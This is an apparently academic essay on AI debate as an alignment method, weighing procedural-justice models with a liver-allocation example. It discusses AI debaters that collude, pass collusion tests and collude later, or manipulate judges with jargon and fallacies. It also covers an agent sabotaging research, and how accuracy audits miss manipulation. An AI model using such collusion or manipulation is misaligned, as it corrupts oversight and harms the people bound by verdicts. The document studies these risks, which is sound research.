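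- Intellectual authority is roughly equal, and does not follow from wealth or political power.

Peter adds conditions like these to the usual ones of political equality. A decision reached under both sets of conditions is legitimate, and there is no further question of whether it is correct. Those who lose have not made an error, and their continued dissent is valuable because it can expose problems with the policy. The hospital should therefore expect opponents of its rule to keep arguing after the verdict, and welcome their arguments.

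The usual form of AI debate fits Longino's conditions badly, because they describe a scientific community better than they describe two opposing advocates. A debater gains only by winning, and under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, one that accepts a criticism and changes its answer should lose. Only the judge can change position in response to criticism. Longino's conditions would give more support to a discussion in which the AI systems could revise their answers, or to a debate that was one step in a longer public argument.

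The coin toss after the debate is also harder for Peter to argue against than an ordinary coin toss, because everyone would still learn what they could from the debate. Peter can still object that people are agents with their own goals, so they should help choose their social arrangements as well as discuss them. That is a good reason to hold an election, but a weaker reason to let a single judge choose for patients who have no vote.

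One can also ask why these four conditions produce knowledge, if not because they tend to lead people to the truth. Peter holds that critical discussion under such conditions is valuable in itself. In *The procedural epistemic value of deliberation*, Peter traces this value to the participants' accountability to one another and treats the accuracy of their resulting beliefs as a separate benefit. Someone who cares only about accuracy will find this unsatisfying. And because Peter's theory concerns legitimacy, it does not answer the nurse's question of whether the hospital's rule is morally acceptable.

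### An ideal debate as the standard

Estlund uses "independent of the procedure" to mean independent of the actual procedure, so an imaginary procedure can supply an independent standard. On this view, the right answer about the livers is the one that would win a debate under ideal conditions, and a real debate is an attempt to find it.

Habermas's "ideal speech situation" is the best-known example of such conditions. As Estlund describes it, the participants are fully informed, have unlimited time, and are influenced only by the force of reasons. Habermas denies that political discussion has to answer to an authority beyond itself. But Estlund argues that if a decision is legitimate when an ideal discussion could have produced it, then any real discussion faces a test that it can fail. Estlund reads Joshua Cohen's own theory of democracy in the same way. Cohen wrote that deliberation determines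 what is good, and Estlund takes this to mean ideal deliberation, which actual deliberation can only approximate.

Some of Habermas's defenders reject this interpretation. *The ideal and reality of epistemic proceduralism* (2017) argues that Estlund mistakenly reads Habermas as treating democratic procedure as an instrument for reaching good results, when Habermas sees it as part of what makes them good. Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, also accuses Estlund of misunderstanding Habermas. Even if Habermas did not hold the view that Estlund describes, others can.

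In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell come close to a position between pure and imperfect procedure. They define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. They leave open whether some actions are objectively and universally good, since nobody can yet train an AI system to aim at that. In their account, the right answer is the one a person would give after having their biases pointed out, being given all the knowledge in the world and thinking for as long as they liked. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium and present debate as a way to approximate it.

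This view treats an ideal debate as pure procedure, because there is no further standard that its winner could fail to meet. It treats a real debate as imperfect procedure, because its verdict can be wrong by the standard of the ideal result. If an unbiased judge rejects the ranking only because neither debater thought of the decisive consideration, the verdict is wrong even though the debate was fair. Fairness in a real debate therefore matters only if it makes the verdict more likely to match the ideal one.

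A fair debate may not bring the judge closer to the ideal verdict. Irving and Askell suggest that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability correct their biases but would make weaker judges more biased. They offer this only as an intuition, but it could happen if two debaters with equal skill and equal time both appealed to a judge's prejudice against patients who drink. Neither would have an unfair advantage, yet the judge would end up further from the ideal verdict.

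Rawls's comparison of markets and legislatures points to the same dependence on the judge. In an ideal market, buyers and sellers produce an efficient result even though each pursues only their own advantage. An ideal legislature needs members who sincerely try to apply principles of justice, and Rawls knew of no way to let them pursue narrow interests and still guarantee just laws. AI debate combines the two, because the debaters only try to win, as traders try to profit, but the judge has to care about the right answer, as a good legislator does. Rawls also thought that even an ideal legislature could pass unjust laws, because its members would try to follow principles that their vote did not create. On the two-level view, the result of an ideal debate cannot be wrong in this way.

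The two-level view works only if ideal debates agree, and they may not. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about some actions even in reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. If ideal debates could end either way, there is no single answer for a real debate to reach.

Rawls describes a range of institutions that are equally just, "meaning that they could be chosen" by people reasoning under ideal constraints. If some ideal debates would adopt the liver ranking and others would reject it, both policies are within the range, and a fair real debate may choose between them. If every ideal debate would reject selling livers, no real debate can make it right. Irving and Askell suggest, more cautiously, that when people would still disagree after reflection, an AI system should choose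 an action that is reasonable either way, or do nothing and leave the question to further human deliberation. A hospital board can keep its present rule while it deliberates, but waiting is not an option for a surgeon who must decide tonight who gets an available liver.

Some evidence suggests that people would accept an ideal debate as a way of settling moral disputes. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States. More than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their moral beliefs in the next ten years. The survey then described seven ways of deciding social policy, including democracy and a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. It asked respondents to imagine a future society whose members were all smarter than anyone alive today, and in which the method had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, respondents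 still leaned towards agreeing that debate would produce a good policy, and they leaned the same way on every other method except asking friends and family.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this only mild evidence, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Most respondents also expected each method to bring society closer to their own opinions, which may have made the methods easier to approve. The debate they endorsed was also set in an imaginary society of unusually wise people. Someone could accept the result of that debate and still reject the verdict of a real judge who had listened to two AI systems for an hour.

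The table compares these views with the gambling model (pure procedure) and the trial model (imperfect procedure).

| View | What makes the verdict right | Can a fair debate be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure procedure | A fair debate actually produced it | No |
| Quasi-pure procedure | It is within the permitted range, and a fair debate selected it | Yes, if the verdict is outside the range |
| Epistemic proceduralism | It meets an independent standard; the debate's tendency to meet that standard makes it binding | Yes, but people may still have to follow the verdict |
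| Pure epistemic proceduralism | Nothing makes it correct; equal participation and open criticism make it legitimate | No, if the criticism met the conditions too |
| Ideal debate as the standard | It would win under ideal conditions | Yes, if an ideal debate would end differently |
| Imperfect procedure | It meets an independent standard | Yes |

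## What a debate protocol must certify under each model

Under each model, the hospital can rely on a verdict only if certain conditions hold, and patients have no reason to take the hospital's word that they do. The organisers therefore have to certify the conditions by giving evidence that others can check. The perfect model requires a proof and evidence that its assumptions hold, which nobody can supply for the moral half of the liver question. The trial and gambling models require other kinds of evidence.

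### One debate or hundreds

On the gambling model, the verdict is right because this debate was fair. The organisers must therefore show that this judge took no bribe and these debaters had equal time. If 99% of debates under the same rules are fair, this one probably was too. But a patient can still ask for evidence that this one was, just as a gambler who lost £100 can ask to see the dice.

Under the trial model, the organisers need to know the protocol's error rate, the share of debates in which it produces the wrong verdict. They cannot learn this from a complete record of one debate, because a protocol that is right barely half the time can still produce a flawless debate. To estimate an error rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, they would need about 320 debates on questions with known answers. A small fault, such as a debater losing ten seconds,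 matters only if faults of that kind make wrong verdicts more common.

The gambling model can also require many debates, because some kinds of unfairness don't show in a single transcript. If the judge sides with the second speaker, nobody can tell from that debate whether the speaking order was the reason. A swap test can help, in which the organisers give a feature, such as speaking second, to each side in turn and compare how often each side wins. The test doesn't require an answer key, so it works for debates about livers.

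### Debaters of equal skill

Carro and colleagues tested several fair conditions on questions without an answer key. They asked four AI models five times for their views on each of 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's view changed, which left 145. One asks whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover, if the doctor has to pay for the supplies. Every model debated every other on each question, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

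The debaters were far from equal. When they wrote their turns simultaneously, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Each model argued both sides of every question, so o3 did not win by having the easier side. If o3 argued for the liver ranking and Gemini argued against it, the ranking would have a large advantage regardless of its merits.

Organisers can use two copies of the same model, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did, but this may not make the two sides equal. Carro and colleagues also rated their four debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, and all had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. Two copies of a model are likely to share a view about livers, so one of them would have to argue against it.

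Grading the arguments might not reveal this handicap. Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5, to compare individual arguments without telling it which model had written them or what that model believed. GPT-5 tended to rate arguments that went against the writer's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though debaters won less often when they argued against their own view. An organiser who wants to certify equal skill should therefore compare win rates.

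Under the trial model, the handicap is welcome if the debaters' own views tend to be right. Carro and colleagues take the handicap as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Under the gambling model, the handicap is unfair because the verdict depends partly on which view of liver allocation the model happened to acquire in training. The organisers could look for two models with opposite views, but would then have to show that the two were equally persuasive in general.

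### Speaking order and length

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, and so had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, and would win 160 or more only about 4% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won so often that chance is very unlikely to explain it.

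Speaking second may not be the only cause, however. The first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own view. The models often switched to the side such a judge would favour, leaving the second speaker with the other side. They switched much less often without a description of the judge. But the description was false, since the actual judge was told only to be objective. The first speaker may therefore have been defending a view that neither it nor the judge held. Carro and colleagues let both models in each pair open debates, which balances differences in skill but does not remove this problem.

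Simultaneous turns prevent either debater from replying to an argument before the other has had a chance to defend it. Readers still have to read one argument first, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments* prepared each debate in both orders, making 200 transcripts from 100 topics. Organisers can certify equal length by counting words.

On the gambling model, equal turns are part of what makes the verdict right. Tossing a coin for the last word might also be fair, since both sides would have the same chance. But the coin would then help decide who gets a liver. On the trial model, the organisers may prefer an unequal order. If wrongly adopting the ranking would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it, they could give the last word to the side opposing it, much as criminal courts place the burden of proof on the prosecution. They could choose the length of the debate by holding debates of several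 lengths on the same factual questions and comparing the errors.

### Access to evidence and collusion

Debaters have equal access to evidence if they can consult the same sources for the same length of time, which the organisers can certify with access logs. Suppose only the debater defending the ranking has the simulation of the British scheme. The organisers could restore equality by giving the simulation to both debaters or to neither. Either might be fair enough under the gambling model, but sharing the simulation is better under the trial model because withholding it from both would make factual mistakes more likely.

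Access matters because advocates do not volunteer facts that hurt their own case. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes an experiment in which people gathered facts for a court either as advocates for a client or as neutral investigators. Both groups searched about equally hard, but the advocates reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported favourable and unfavourable facts at nearly the same rate. A judge who relies on two advocates may never hear a fact that counts against the ranking unless the advocate opposing the ranking can find it.

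The debaters must also not collude, for example by ignoring each other's mistakes. To test for this, the organisers could plant a false survival figure in one debater's case, after checking that the other can spot such errors when working alone. If the other debater doesn't point out the error, the two may be colluding. But a system that recognised the test could pass it and collude later.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests a test that does not depend on a planted mistake. The developers stop training one debater and continue to train its opponent against it. If the first debater's rewards do not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not avoiding better strategies. If they fall sharply, the opponent had been missing winning replies, perhaps deliberately. The paper lists several such ideas but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of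 this kind. Both models need such evidence, because gamblers would not accept a fixed match as a fair bet, and a judge who hears only what two colluding systems choose to reveal is likely to make more errors.

### A judge who listens and understands

On factual questions, organisers can recruit judges with opposite starting views and see whether debate makes both groups more accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. In a debate about livers, the organisers could only compare how often supporters and opponents of the ranking changed their minds. Suppose 25% of opponents switched but only 5% of supporters did. On the trial model, the supporters may have been right from the start. That explanation is unavailable on the gambling model, so its defender should check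 whether the supporters were listening.

The AI judge used by Carro and colleagues usually gave the same answer to a question whoever was arguing. Its most common answer to each question accounted for 84.5% of its judgements in simultaneous debates (24 per question) and 85.9% when the debaters took turns (12 per question). The researchers suggest that its existing beliefs strongly influenced its answers. Some of the dilemmas were also easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, and dropping the questions on which models changed their view may have increased the share of easy ones. To separate these explanations, organisers could ask judges for their answers before the debate and use only questions on which people disagree. If judges nearly always keep their first answer, the debate contributes very little under either model of procedural justice.

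The organisers can test understanding by asking judges to restate each side's best argument and asking that side's supporters whether the restatement is accurate. They can also plant known traps in the debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses debates written around four: anchoring on an early impression, overlooked fallacies, jargon and verbosity. On the trial model, a judge's confusion is a problem because it causes errors. On the gambling model, a judge who understands nothing is little better than a coin, so the verdict would not meaningfully be the result of a debate.

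Certifying that a judge is unbiased is harder, because people disagree about what counts as bias. Someone with a financial interest in a transplant centre is clearly unsuitable, but someone who believes that every patient is owed a comparable chance has a moral view about the question. If the organisers excluded everyone with such a view, they would be left with people who had never thought about it. They could instead balance the panel between opposing beliefs, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*. That study also did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, which is sensible when debaters adapt to their audience.

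### Patients' voices and a public record

People value the chance to speak even if they know it cannot change the result, according to research that Sevier reviews. This is a reason to include patients under the gambling model, where giving those affected a voice can be part of what makes the debate fair. AI debaters represent positions, so a debate can give both positions equal time without any patient being heard. The organisers could show the arguments to patients with a second chronic illness and ask whether any debater made the case they would have made. They could also record every statement patients submitted and whether a debater answered it.

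On the trial model, patients' statements are valuable only if they make the verdict more accurate. They may well, because patients know things about living with liver disease that a survival forecast leaves out. The organisers could run debates on factual questions with and without these statements and compare the error rates. If the statements made no difference, the trial model would give no reason to keep them. The law article *Procedural justice* requires participation as well as accuracy, and applies both principles to mass litigation, in which courts combine many people's claims. A national list raises a similar problem, since a few patients have to speak for everyone on it.

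A public record allows outsiders to check the other conditions. It should contain the debaters' instructions, the model versions, the access logs and the judge's decision. It should also include abandoned debates, because otherwise the organisers could hold several and publish only the one they liked. A debate without a record may have been fair, but the organisers cannot certify that it was. On the trial model, they could publish an error rate and keep the transcripts private, though outsiders would then find it harder to learn why errors occurred. However, publicity may lead patients to withhold medical details and judges to avoid unpopular verdicts.

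### What a safety case certifies

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

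1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions during a task, ε is 1%, and successful sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The company should expect at most about 10 bad actions. The company also resets the agent's computers after each task, so that bad actions do not accumulate across tasks.

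This argument fits the trial model. It begins with mathematical results about ideal play, but training only approximates ideal play, so the argument ends with an error rate for the system. It sets aside random mistakes by judges, which should average out over training, and concentrates on systematic ones. On the gambling model, random faults do not average out. If one debater's final message fails to arrive, that debate is unfair, however many others run without the fault. The part of the sketch closest to the gambling model is a recommendation that developers provide evidence that they will follow the protocol, for example by committing to regular checks by outsiders.

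The sketch limits the agent to questions about AI research and explicitly excludes value judgements. Two of its four claims would be hard to defend if the argument were extended to allocating livers. The second claim requires that human judgements not contain too much systematic error. The sketch suggests comparing people's judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics and, in other fields, checking whether they look reasonable or show familiar biases. It notes that results from mathematics may not carry over and that people may have unknown biases. The fourth claim requires that a few mistakes do little damage, but a single wrong verdict about the ranking could affect every patient on the list.

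The safety case format would still be useful on the gambling model. The main claim would be that the debate which adopted the ranking was fair. Separate claims about speaking time, evidence and the judge would support it, each with its own records. The sketch also lists *defeaters*, possible facts that would undermine the evidence. One defeater for the claim about the judge is that the judge knew which verdict the hospital board wanted, and the organisers would have to explain how they had ruled this out.

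*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Such cases tend to justify a system developers have already built, whereas traditional safety cases help people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies most strongly to the trial model, because an error rate may no longer be accurate once the organisers change the debaters, the judges or the type of question. Evidence that a past debate was fair remains valid after such changes, but it is only weak evidence that a later debate is fair.

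### Disputes about truth and disputes about justice

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued in "A Theory of Procedure" (1978) that different disputes need different procedures. Sevier describes their theory in detail. In a *cognitive conflict*, such as a scientific disagreement, everybody benefits from finding the correct answer, so the main aim is truth. In a *conflict of interest*, any solution gives one party more at another's expense. The parties will not agree that any solution is correct, so the main aim is justice, meaning a fair distribution reached by a fair process.

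Thibaut and Walker classified procedures by who has *decision control*, the power to determine the outcome, and who has *process control*, the power to choose the information on which the decision rests. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge has both. Thibaut and Walker recommended this for disputes about truth, because a neutral investigator can search for evidence systematically. In an adversarial procedure, the judge decides but the parties choose what to present. Thibaut and Walker recommended this for disputes about justice, because people regard a result as fairer if they could present their own case.

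The trial model suits cognitive conflicts, and the gambling model is more plausible for conflicts of interest. AI debate is adversarial, so on this theory it should work better for questions about justice than for the factual questions on which researchers usually test it. But the people in dispute in a lawsuit control what the court hears, whereas in an AI debate two AI systems have that control, and a patient may have no more say than in an inquisitorial procedure. AI debate therefore lacks the feature that made adversarial procedures attractive for disputes about justice, unless the organisers give patients some control over the arguments.

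The theory also understates how much opposition can help a judge find the truth. Sevier reports another experiment, in which information about earlier, similar cases influenced judges under an inquisitorial procedure but not under an adversarial one. Two advocates may therefore keep a judge from deciding too soon, even though each hides unfavourable facts.

Thibaut and Walker thought that a few disputes involve both kinds of conflict, and proposed settling these in two stages. The hospital could first have neutral investigators, or a protocol with a known error rate, estimate how many years of life each rule would save. It could then hold a debate about how much a comparable chance should count, and certify that the debate was fair. This is a good plan if the organisers can separate the two questions. When American policymakers considered a special court for scientific disputes in the 1970s,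 critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from social and moral questions. The same doubt arises with livers, because even a seemingly technical choice, such as whether forecasts should cover five years after a transplant or the rest of the patient's life, can change who benefits from the ranking.

### Why seeming fair is not enough

Sevier tested how the public sees these distinctions. People thought a murder trial about who committed the crime was mainly a search for truth, and deciding the punishment was mainly a matter of justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when the procedure matched the aim of the dispute. These findings could help the hospital choose a procedure that patients will accept. But a larger study shows that acceptance is not evidence that the debate was fair.

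In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some read about a decision by a human, some about one by an algorithm, and others about a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice of a talk about the research, adds that the human judge's review was either thorough or brief.

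People thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed the difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a badly flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate.

Suppose a hospital board hires a judge who skims each liver debate for two minutes and then signs a verdict drafted by an AI system. A survey might find that the public considers this as fair as a careful decision, but it would not show whether the judge had listened, because the result would be much the same either way. An average approval rating could also hide distrust among the patients with most to lose. The trial model requires evidence of how often such a judge is wrong, and the gambling model requires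 evidence that this judge read this debate, such as the time they spent on it and their answers to questions about the arguments.

### Designing a debate without knowing which model is right

An organiser who is unsure whether the liver question has a right answer can start with conditions that both models support, such as equal access to the available evidence, debaters who try to win, and a judge who understands the arguments and has no private interest in the result. Simultaneous turns and a record that outsiders can inspect also help under both models, unless one of these turns out to make debates less accurate.

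| Choice | What accuracy may favour | What fairness may favour | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | More weight for confident judges | One vote for each judge | Use weights only for factual questions |
| Number of debates | Several, to reduce chance errors | One, so nobody can pick the result | Fix an odd number in advance and let the majority decide |
| Choosing judges | People who score well on settled cases | People who represent those affected | Draw a representative panel and help its members understand the evidence |
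| Choosing debaters | Systems that are best at defending right answers | Systems that are equally persuasive | Use two copies of a strong model and have each argue both sides |

If each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, one judge who reports 95 out of 100 can outvote two who report 45 each. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, this kind of weighting made small groups of people slightly more accurate. But the questions were factual, and nobody has shown that confident people are better judges of what patients are owed. The organisers can therefore weight votes by confidence when the panel assesses survival forecasts and count votes equally on the moral question, with no known loss of accuracy.

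Repeating the debate can also satisfy both models. If each debate has a 58% chance of reaching the right verdict and errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 65% of the time. Under the gambling model, the series can count as the procedure if the organisers announce the number of debates and the majority rule in advance.

The choice of judges is harder to settle by compromise. Suppose a representative panel is right about survival forecasts 60% of the time even after training, while a panel of transplant doctors is right 80% of the time. The two-stage plan would have the doctors judge the forecasts and the representative panel judge the moral question. But patients might object that the doctors had shaped the moral debate by choosing which forecasts to present. An organiser who takes the gambling model seriously would give patients a say in which forecasts are presented, even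 if this made the forecasts a little less accurate.

The hospital could then publish two certificates with its verdict. The first would document how this debate met each fair condition, so patients who hold the gambling model could check whether anything had gone wrong. The second would give the protocol's error rate on questions with known answers. Patients who hold the trial model would find a figure there for the survival forecasts, but none for the claim that a patient is owed a comparable chance.

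## How manipulation shows up under each model

A hospital could publish both certificates in good faith even if one debater won by manipulating the judge. Equal speaking time does not prevent manipulation, and the protocol's error rate may be the same with or without it.

### What counts as manipulation

A debater manipulates a judge by exploiting a weakness in judgement instead of giving a reason that bears on the question. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and contrasts manipulation with persuasion through reasons that people can consciously evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts more weight on awareness. It describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs.

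In the liver debate, a debater gives a reason when it shows that ranking patients by years gained saves more years of life. It can also manipulate the judge, even in the same speech, by repeating that claim in statistical language the judge cannot follow and winning because the language sounds rigorous.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One popular version of the first account defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits framing effects, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people notice. In one example of framing, there is evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The trickery account includes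 exaggeration but leaves out peer pressure. The pressure account includes that, but not quiet misdirection. A debater could use any of these tactics on a judge, for instance by describing only the survivors under its preferred rule, or by saying that every decent person already supports the ranking. The definition in terms of weaknesses in judgement includes them all.

Appeals to emotion are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about smoking do not seem manipulative, even if they contain no new information, and that the Golden Rule works by asking people to imagine being on the receiving end. A debater might ask the judge to imagine being Ana, who would die soonest without the liver. Someone who thinks every patient has a claim to a comparable chance may say that this helps the judge understand what the ranking does to her. A utilitarian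 may say that a vivid story about one patient distracts the judge from the years of life that other patients would lose. They disagree about whether the appeal is manipulative because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Such disagreement is much less likely in a detective story, where everyone agrees that a fingerprint is relevant to who committed the crime and that the length of a speech is not.

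Some philosophers also count influence as manipulation only if the manipulator regards the reasons it offers as bad ones. Organisers of AI debates don't need this condition. Developers reward debaters for winning, so a debater may learn to manipulate even without anything like an intention to mislead, and the judge is no better off when that intention is missing.

### A failed assumption, a cause of error or a breach

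Suppose the debater defending the ranking wins because its technical vocabulary impresses the judge. What has gone wrong depends on the model.

If debate is a perfect procedure, manipulation means that one of the proof's assumptions has failed. The theorems assume that the answers of the oracle, O, are fixed, even if some are mistaken. If a judge answers a question one way when it is in plain words and the opposite way when it is in jargon, O has no single answer to that question, so the theorems are still true but do not apply to the debate.

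On the trial model, manipulation is a cause of error, like a confusing witness. If manipulation didn't affect how often the debate reached the wrong answer, someone who cared only about accuracy would have no objection to it.

On the gambling model, manipulation breaches the fair conditions, so the verdict is invalid. If a player uses loaded dice, the other players lose their money unfairly, even if they would also have lost with fair dice.

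Manipulation in a debate works on the judge, so it is more like interfering with the dealer in poker than like bluffing, which deceives an opponent who can bluff back. This weakens one possible defense of manipulation under the gambling model, that debaters could agree to allow any rhetoric that works, just as poker players accept bluffing when they sit down. The patients who have to live with the verdict have also not agreed to such a game.

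*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that fits the trial and gambling models well. A *process harm* is an attempt to subvert someone's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not it works. An *outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, to their detriment. Under the trial model, the outcome matters, and the relevant detriment is a wrong verdict. Under the gambling model, the process matters, but not every attempt at manipulation makes it unfair. If the judge spots the jargon, ignores it and decides on the reasons, the debate may still have been fair, just as a game is still fair if the dealer removes the loaded dice before anyone throws them.

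### How much manipulation moved human judges

Liu and colleagues measured how manipulation affects people. Each of 369 participants read one of 68 debates about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In all but four of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation (anchoring, fallacies, jargon or verbosity). That side was sometimes accusing the true culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Because the researchers knew who the culprit was, they could separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of being right.

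Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker manipulated them, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulating side. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small or quite large. Estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, as only about 75 people saw each kind, and there was no evidence that one kind works better than another.

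The experiment gives stronger evidence that it matters which side manipulates than it does about how much a manipulator gains over an honest debate. Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time in debates without manipulation, more often than when the first speaker manipulated them. Only 72 people read the debates without manipulation, so this figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But the debaters did not tailor their tactics to individual readers, and tailoring might have made those tactics more effective.

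Most participants could not identify the manipulation. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55.2% reported noticing some bias, but so did 48.6% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulating side. They sided with the manipulator 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising manipulation may offer some protection. But they were no better at identifying the culprit in the case being debated, perhaps because some discounted a manipulative speech that happened to be right.

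People who said they were familiar with the kind of manipulation used in their debate followed it as often as other people did. The most confident participants were right less than half the time, and confident people were slightly more likely to side with the manipulator. In the experiment on scientific discoveries, by contrast, confident human judges were right 75% of the time. A board that uses confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would therefore have to check that confidence still predicts accuracy when debaters manipulate the judge.

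### What an accuracy audit can miss

The following example is an illustration, and its starting figure is invented. Judges are right in 60% of debates without manipulation, and manipulation shifts their verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side uses it. They are then right 68.6% of the time when the right side manipulates them and 51.4% of the time when the wrong side does. If one side manipulates the judge in every debate, and the right and wrong sides do so equally often, average accuracy is

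(68.6% + 51.4%) / 2 = 60%

An organiser who audited the protocol by comparing its verdicts with an answer key would find the same accuracy as before, even though manipulation would produce about nine extra right verdicts and nine extra wrong ones in every 200 debates. Something similar happened in the detective experiment, where the researchers assigned manipulation to each side about equally often. According to Liu and colleagues' published counts, participants were right 51.5% of the time in manipulated debates and 51.4% in the others.

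In the illustration, a swap test reveals the problem, because the right side's win rate is 17.2 percentage points higher when it uses the manipulative style than when its opponent does.

Manipulation does lower accuracy if the wrong side uses it more often. This is plausible, because a debater with weak reasons has more need of other tactics, although the detective experiment could not test it. If four in five manipulators are on the wrong side, accuracy becomes

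0.2 × 68.6% + 0.8 × 51.4% ≈ 55%

An audit would need about 1,400 debates with manipulation and 1,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance threshold. The swap test would need about 125 debates in each arrangement to detect the 17.2-point difference with the same reliability.

The swap test misses some manipulation too. Both debaters might use so much jargon that the judge follows neither and partly guesses, reducing accuracy to, say, 52%. Swapping their styles would change nothing, because both confuse the judge equally. The table compares the three cases.

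| Who manipulates the judge | Average accuracy (60% without manipulation) | Difference in a swap test |
|---|---|---|
| The right and wrong sides, equally often | 60% | 17.2 points |
| The wrong side, in four debates out of five | 55% | 17.2 points |
| Both sides at once, with equal effect | 52% | None |

The difference is the same in the first two rows because a swap test measures how far a tactic moves judges, not how often debaters use it or for which side. An organiser who holds the trial model therefore needs the audit as well, and may decide that the protocol in the first row is good enough for some purposes. Someone who holds the gambling model would reject all three protocols, because every verdict that depended on manipulation would lack standing, including those in the first row, where average accuracy did not change.

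Developers who use debate for training have a further reason to worry about the first row. A manipulative debater wins more often on either side of a question, so training will reinforce the tactic even while accuracy looks normal. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's word count in their mathematics experiment because the critic otherwise learned to exploit the judge. They warn that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements.

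### Manipulation in favour of the right answer

If it really is acceptable for the hospital to rank its patients by years gained, but the judge approves the ranking only because the debater's vocabulary is impressive, the judge has reached the right verdict for a bad reason. This counts as manipulation on the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it. Renzo holds that a manipulator interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and may succeed by getting them to do what they already had reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

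On the trial model, the debate error is zero, and the manipulation may even have prevented a mistake. If the judge began with a prejudice against patients who drink, a debater who exploited the judge's sympathy might have offset it. The trial model makes this hard to object to in a single case. But the organisers cannot allow manipulation only for the right answer, because they would need to know the answer to enforce that rule, and if they allow it for both sides, they also allow it for the wrong answer.

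The trial model also has a surprising implication for a hospital board that discovers the manipulation later. Take the board member who was 80% confident in the ranking before the debate, and keep the figures from the illustration. If nobody had manipulated the judge, a verdict for the ranking would have raised that confidence to 86%. With manipulation in favour of the ranking, a judge would find for it 68.6% of the time if it were permissible and 48.6% if it were not. The odds are then

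4 × (0.686 / 0.486) ≈ 5.6

This corresponds to 85% confidence, so the discovery hardly matters. The judge still responded to the arguments to some degree, and the manipulation was too weak to hide that.

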